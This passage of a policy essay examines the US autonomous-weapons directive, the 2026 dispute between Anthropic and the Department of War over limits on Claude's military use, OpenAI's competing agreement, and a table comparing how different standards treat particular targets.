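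The directive is flexible for good reason. A rule that a person must approve every shot could disable a defensive system that has four seconds to stop a missile, and approval in that time would add no real judgement. But for harder cases, the directive sets no limit on how many hours may pass after the officer's decision and no minimum for how much he must know about the people in the valley. Two officers could reach opposite conclusions about whether a drone searching a village under the same order was under appropriate human judgement, and both could cite the directive. The directive is also department policy rather than statute, so a later secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

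### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a contract dispute over whether a supplier may set limits stricter than the law. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the American military but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded that the company permit all lawful uses.

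In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He said current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He did not claim that autonomous weapons are always wrong, and he allowed that they might prove essential to national defence. The limit was therefore much narrower than the objections based on respect or the exchange of rights. It left the military free to use Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, and Anthropic could drop the limit if the models became reliable.

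The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that Congress created mainly to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying on government systems through their suppliers. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. The government answered that it could not rely on a supplier that might alter or disable its software during a military operation.

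The first court rulings differed. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing unlawful retaliation. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a separate statute, while it heard the case. Neither ruling was a final judgment or decided whether armies should use autonomous weapons.

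OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The terms it published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve every target, so this restriction leaves open much of what Anthropic had refused. OpenAI also said that it would provide the models only through the cloud, which would make them hard to install in a drone, and that it would keep its own safeguards running. These technical conditions may restrict the military more than the agreement's wording does.

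The strongest argument for the department is that it is publicly accountable for how it fights. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money, and courts can try an officer, but none of them chose the managers of a software company. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander might have to check a dozen contracts before using one system. Terms that seem clear when written can also be hard to apply in combat. A company that forbids "fully autonomous weapons" may not have decided whether that covers a missile interceptor, and the crew of a ship under attack has no time to ask.

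Anthropic's side can accept that elected governments make military policy and still deny that a company must help with every part of it. A government that wants an autonomous weapon may build one or buy it from another supplier. The developer may also know better than its customer how a model fails, and a lawful use can still be reckless. Similarly, an engineer who refuses to certify a bridge for heavy lorries is not setting transport policy. This comparison best supports limits based on reliability. It gives less support to a company that refuses because it opposes a particular war, although that company could appeal to freedom of conscience.

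These arguments conflict less than they might seem to. The department and the company can each refuse a deal over the conditions attached to the software. The label goes further, because it can affect the company's business with other contractors. To justify it, the government needs evidence that the company is a danger to its systems, and disagreement about contract terms is at most weak evidence of that. A record of a supplier interfering with software already in use would be much stronger evidence.

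### Whom the limits allow a machine to attack

Two of the earlier cases show how these standards differ. The table assumes that each actor applies its own limit correctly.

| Standard | Lone minister on the road | Conscript in the trench before the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 text | Forbidden | Not forbidden on the usual reading |
| ICRC proposal | Forbidden | Forbidden for an autonomous weapon |
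| US directive | Forbidden | Not forbidden, if the weapon meets its conditions |
| Anthropic's limit | Forbidden, if the user also obeys the law | A person must make the decision |
| All lawful uses | Forbidden | Not forbidden on the usual reading |

None of these documents authorises a system to attack someone the law protects. The ICRC, the directive and Anthropic each add restrictions to those in the law, and none adds an exception for guilty civilians or dangerous prisoners. The directive's waiver for urgent military need leaves the law of war in place. Governments and companies have disagreed bitterly about how much further than the law to go, but none has proposed in these documents that a machine be allowed to apply McMahan's exception.

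A system can still kill protected people under any of these standards if its data are wrong, as the school in Minab showed. The meaning of "lawful" also depends on who interprets it. If software helped to find the boats in the Caribbean, for example, a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses could object only by disputing the government's reading of the law, while one whose contract ruled out that use could cite the contract.
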